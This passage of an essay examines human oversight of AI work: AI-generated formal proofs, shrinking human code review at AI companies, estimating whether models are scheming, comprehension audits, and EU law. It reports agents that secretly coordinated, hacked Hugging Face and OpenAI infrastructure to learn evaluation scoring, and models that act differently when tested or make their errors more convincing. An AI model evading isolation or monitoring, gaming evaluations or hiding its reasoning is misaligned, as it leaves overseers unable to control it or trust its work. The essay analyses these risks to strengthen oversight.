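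AI may also be able to shorten its own proofs. Lean rejects any edit that breaks a proof, so a model can try thousands of edits without introducing an unnoticed error. *Par for the Proof* (2026) describes a system that does this, and Aryal cites another, ProofOptimizer, that more than halved the length of proofs of competition problems. But a shorter proof can be harder to follow, for example when it uses a two-word command that tells Lean to search for the proof and doesn't explain any of the reasoning.

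Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the Riemann argument massively, perhaps immediately. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) is less hopeful about AI proofs in general, and considers it plausible that some have no structure that would allow them to be shortened. The Riemann proof is probably not one of these, because Alpöge could describe its main idea in a few sentences, as derived from a known argument for a simpler case. That description is still far from a proof that a number theorist could read and check.

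### Whether a certificate is enough

Some mathematicians think it matters little at first that nobody understands a correct proof. András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries. He wants people to remain able to understand mathematics, but he doesn't want to leave problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Letovsky sees the complaint that AI proofs lack insight as another case of people raising the standard once a machine has met it.

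Unreadable proofs aren't new either. *Truth Without Comprehension* describes an earlier computer proof in combinatorics that takes up about 70 gigabytes when compressed, compared with 7.7 gigabytes for the exported Riemann proof.

Other mathematicians object that this means taking results on trust. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean but considers doing so "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself.

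Trust has moved from the people who review papers to the people who write checkers. But anyone with access to a machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory can rerun con-leche on the Riemann proof, whereas a layperson who trusts a surgeon cannot repeat the operation. A layperson therefore does not have to take Anthropic's word for the result, but she does have to rely on experts to tell her what the two-line statement means, unless she can read it herself.

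In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a certificate alone is not enough for mathematicians to accept a theorem. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read it, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This takes human attention, and DeMillo and Lipton expect releases such as OpenAI's to use it up. If an expert needed two weeks to review each of the 722 papers, reviewing them all would take about 29 years of work. A few hundred mathematicians could manage that once, but not every month. Lean reduces the number of papers they need to check for errors, but they still have to work out which are worth reading.

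De Toffoli and Duede say in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from. By that definition, Alpöge's code isn't a proof. They disagree with the Lean community mostly about what mathematics is for, and this disagreement leaves open whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

The objection in Cohn (2026), *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, matters more for oversight. Cohn argues that understanding cannot be separated from usefulness, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to ask. Someone has to decide which statement to prove and notice if it is the wrong one. A checker doesn't help with either task, and experts who stopped reading proofs might get worse at both.

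### How far this extends beyond mathematics

Premise 1 of the argument, that judging work takes about as much competence as producing it, fails for the Riemann proof. Nobody had managed to prove the hypothesis in more than 160 years, yet people established in a day that the proof was correct, even though nobody fully understands it.

They still needed a few experts, mostly for work done beforehand. Specialists had written and vetted the two-line definition for Mathlib, and everyone who checks a proof of the hypothesis can use it. This is a much better use of scarce expertise than having someone read each proof. This advantage may not last if AI systems also write the definitions, because a correct proof that relies on definitions no person has checked may prove something other than the intended theorem. Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that Axiom used, has 6.5 million lines, nearly three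 times as many as Mathlib.

Software is the most promising field outside mathematics, because a computer can also check a proof that a program meets a specification. But someone has to write the specification. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts customers by name, and specifies only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The company also has to require that every customer appear exactly once. A complete specification is easy to write for a sorting program, but one for an air traffic control system would be very hard to write and to check.

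In most other fields, such as law and transport planning, nobody can write a specification. A computer can check the arithmetic in a transport plan, but people still have to judge whether its assumptions about future traffic are reasonable.

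## What happens to human review inside AI companies

Most of the code and research that AI companies produce has no complete specification that a computer could check it against, so the companies have relied on people to review it. AI systems now produce much of this code and research, and mistakes in it can end up in the next generation of models. The reviewers include some of the best-qualified people in the world, so if review fails there, a lack of qualifications is unlikely to be the main reason.

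### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the real gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller, because lines of code measure quantity. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from Google that AI writes 75% of its code and from OpenAI that AI writes 80%.

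AI's share of research is smaller but growing. Bodkin and colleagues also cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. In October, the agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of task, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)).

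OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a system. But some of them now read little of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's model Astra to read what the first one produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are only two people's accounts, and OpenAI has not published figures on how much of the code its staff read.

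The published success rates don't settle this, because both companies used AI to judge whether agents had succeeded, OpenAI for its September figures and Anthropic for its coding sessions. A drop in human interventions is also ambiguous. People may intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because they have stopped looking for them.

Academic scientists seem to check selectively. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required more expertise. They may also have checked answers without telling ChatGPT, so they probably checked more often than that.

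### Fewer comments per line

Outsiders can observe code review in open-source projects but not inside the leading companies. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code collections from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They analysed pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can review before the project accepts them. The sample included between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter.

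The table leaves out 42 accounts that submitted changes in very large numbers. The last two rows are calculated from the published totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that another person reviewed | about 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
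| Comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, and by about as much in projects that were active throughout. Most of this decline came from changes getting longer, as the number of comments per change fell by only about a quarter. People were still reviewing most changes.

For the 42 high-volume accounts, the share of changes that a person reviewed dropped from about half to 20%. In projects active throughout, the share was still 44% in June 2026, so most of the drop comes from differences in which projects were in the sample. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may have used ordinary automation instead of AI.

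Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer who understands a change and finds nothing wrong may write nothing, and AI reviewers may now point out problems that people used to mention. The line counts include program-generated files, which nobody would normally read. The study detected AI use in 17% of changes by the end, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace. Review practices inside Anthropic or OpenAI could be better or worse than in these projects.

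### Too much to read, or too hard to read

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human reviewers before its difficulty does, and their data fit this expectation. Outside the high-volume accounts, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments per month in June 2026 as in early 2024, but on nearly five times as much code. Some of the additional code came from new projects, but regular contributors also submitted more. The median contributor submitted 17,700 lines a quarter, up from 6,300.

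According to Anthropic, many of its staff consider Claude's code about as good as human code, including in how easily another engineer can understand it, but human review has still become a bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' code would need 32 hours to review eight times as much at the same pace.

However, having too much to review can eventually make the review itself too difficult. An engineer who has not read a system's code for six months has to learn how it works before she can judge a change to it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That employee could presumably understand the code but has lost track of it. Hiring more reviewers would not help quickly, because they would also have to learn the system.

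People also review less carefully when they have to approve too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to the requests. The paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests often miss errors.

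Anthropic now uses an automated Claude reviewer to read every proposed code change. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so automated review can help even where the human experts are excellent. But the reviewer would have missed the other two thirds, and as AI writes more of the code, a reviewer based on the same model may overlook the same mistakes as the model that wrote it.

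### Errors that survive review

A careful reader with enough time could find most coding mistakes, but safety research also involves judgements that careful readers often get wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on making AI systems safe. Each generation of agents would help people estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate was low enough, the developer would deploy the new generation, which would then help assess its successor.

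Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the agents was trying to sabotage it. Researchers can't safely test a powerful system by giving it a chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far it applies to the real system. Experts can disagree about this, and may all be wrong in the same direction.

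Training agents on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to find, because it penalises only the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain.

| | Before training | After training |
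|---|---|---|
| Errors in the research | 200 | 100 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 100 | 18 |
| Errors reviewers miss | 100 | 82 |

The reviewers see 82% fewer errors and may conclude that the agent has become very reliable, but the number of errors they miss has fallen by only 18%. Training still helps in this example, but it could do harm if the agent learned to make its errors more convincing, as the small models in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment did.

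Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't know to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Some of the agents' arguments might use concepts that people can't follow at all.

Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten studies all find it safe. A safe system would always pass a study, while a scheming one would pass one time in three. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if the theory is wrong, a scheming system would pass every study. The chance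 of scheming is then about 1 in 11. Reviewers could check each study thoroughly and still not notice that the studies share this weakness.

Human research has the same problems, and science usually overcomes them because later experiments expose the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety researchers may not get that opportunity, since the first clear evidence of a mistake could be a catastrophe. Their argument is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm as soon as a company deploys them, and weaker for current systems, whose errors, they acknowledge, are often fairly easy to catch.

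Researchers see two possible ways to oversee agents on tasks that people can't check. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the agents to do equally well on the others, but they would need a way to predict whether this works. Or they could use scalable oversight methods, such as debate, to split hard judgements into easier ones, but these methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share an assumption.

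Researchers could test both approaches on problems that people solved after an agent's training cutoff, because the answers are known but the agent has not seen them. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team use AI to try to find them. This would measure how many errors reviewers miss, which companies can't learn from the number that reviewers catch.

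### What works today and what might stop working

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* is more positive about the present. It draws on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems. Overseers don't need to be better than a system at its task to monitor its actions, read the reasoning it writes as it works, test its behaviour or examine its internal activity.

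But the institute also lists more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and considers newer methods too immature to make up for the loss. For example, leading models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers could also build models that reason in hidden internal states instead of readable text. Few developers routinely track the properties that oversight depends on, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing.

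The experts disagreed about whether these hidden-reasoning designs will replace today's models, and about whether monitoring and blocking a system's actions would be enough to prevent harm. If it would, people could control a system without knowing its aims; otherwise, they would need good evidence of those aims before deployment. The experts were divided on whether current tests provide that evidence. Some doubted that a system's response to staged opportunities to misbehave is much evidence of how it would act in real use, or that a model trained to be honest and open about its reasoning would remain so outside training.

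### Whether better experts would have prevented the incidents

The best-known failures of control so far happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and in July the company discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack in August. It found that the agents should have been isolated from each other, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an evaluation was scored.

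The agents' isolation failed, and nobody was paying enough attention to the right place. Lack of expertise doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because an ordinary engineer who saw supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages would have known that something was wrong. To address these weaknesses, OpenAI shut down the service in which agents ran during training, restored it with more restrictions, and extended its monitoring. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Once OpenAI knew about the problem, it could stop the agents without understanding all of their research.

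However, recorded incidents are a biased sample. If an agent subtly changed a training method and no reviewer could recognise the change as harmful, nobody would record an incident. The OpenAI cases show that lack of attention and poor containment are enough to cause a serious failure, but not how often lack of expertise causes one.

Restricting one model may also have less effect than it seems to. In August, OpenAI limited Astra to more secure environments because of its possible hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

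### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether a company's staff understand the work they have approved. Outside auditors choose a piece of research or code and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. The staff get little notice and may not use AI to answer. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect, in the depth that its tier requires:

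| Tier | What it covers | What staff must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, how the team made its decisions | A thorough explanation |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results | Good knowledge and proper care |
| Limited | Why an AI model behaves as it does internally | No more than the industry generally knows |

If the team fails, the company may not release any system that depends on the work until the team corrects the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the department's right to release anything.

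In an invented example, a team explains well the design of its system for choosing the best version of a model. An auditor asks what happens to test runs that stop early. The team leader answers that the system excludes them, but the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A version could therefore win on tests it never finished, and nobody on the team knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although people had reviewed every change to the code.

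As with checking a sample of AI answers, the number of audits needed doesn't grow with the volume of work. If staff fail to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If they fail to understand only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. They also cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more carefully, so the prospect of an audit might itself improve review.

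No AI company has tried such an audit yet. It is designed to test whether a team understands its analysis rather than whether the analysis is correct, so a team can pass with flawed work. It would help more when staff are inattentive than when the work is too difficult for them. If AI research became too hard for every expert, staff would fail the audit and auditors would be unable to question them. The company would then have to stop using that research or lower the standard, and competition would push it to lower the standard.

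Independent evaluators need access to the company, and some are starting to get it. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving them access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had such access and that the company could not veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions. Evaluators with this access can notice weak monitoring that a company has overlooked or would prefer not to mention. But neither company's commitment includes testing whether its staff understand their own work.

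### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

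The law doesn't specify how well overseers must understand a system. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether anyone could realistically do it at every decision. For example, a company might appoint a qualified doctor to check an AI system's diagnoses but give her only 30 seconds for each.

The duties also mostly don't cover the review of AI research inside AI companies. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as employment, education and policing, but not coding and research agents. Bodkin and colleagues point out a similar gap in rules that take effect when a model is publicly released, because several recent incidents involved unreleased models that companies were using internally.
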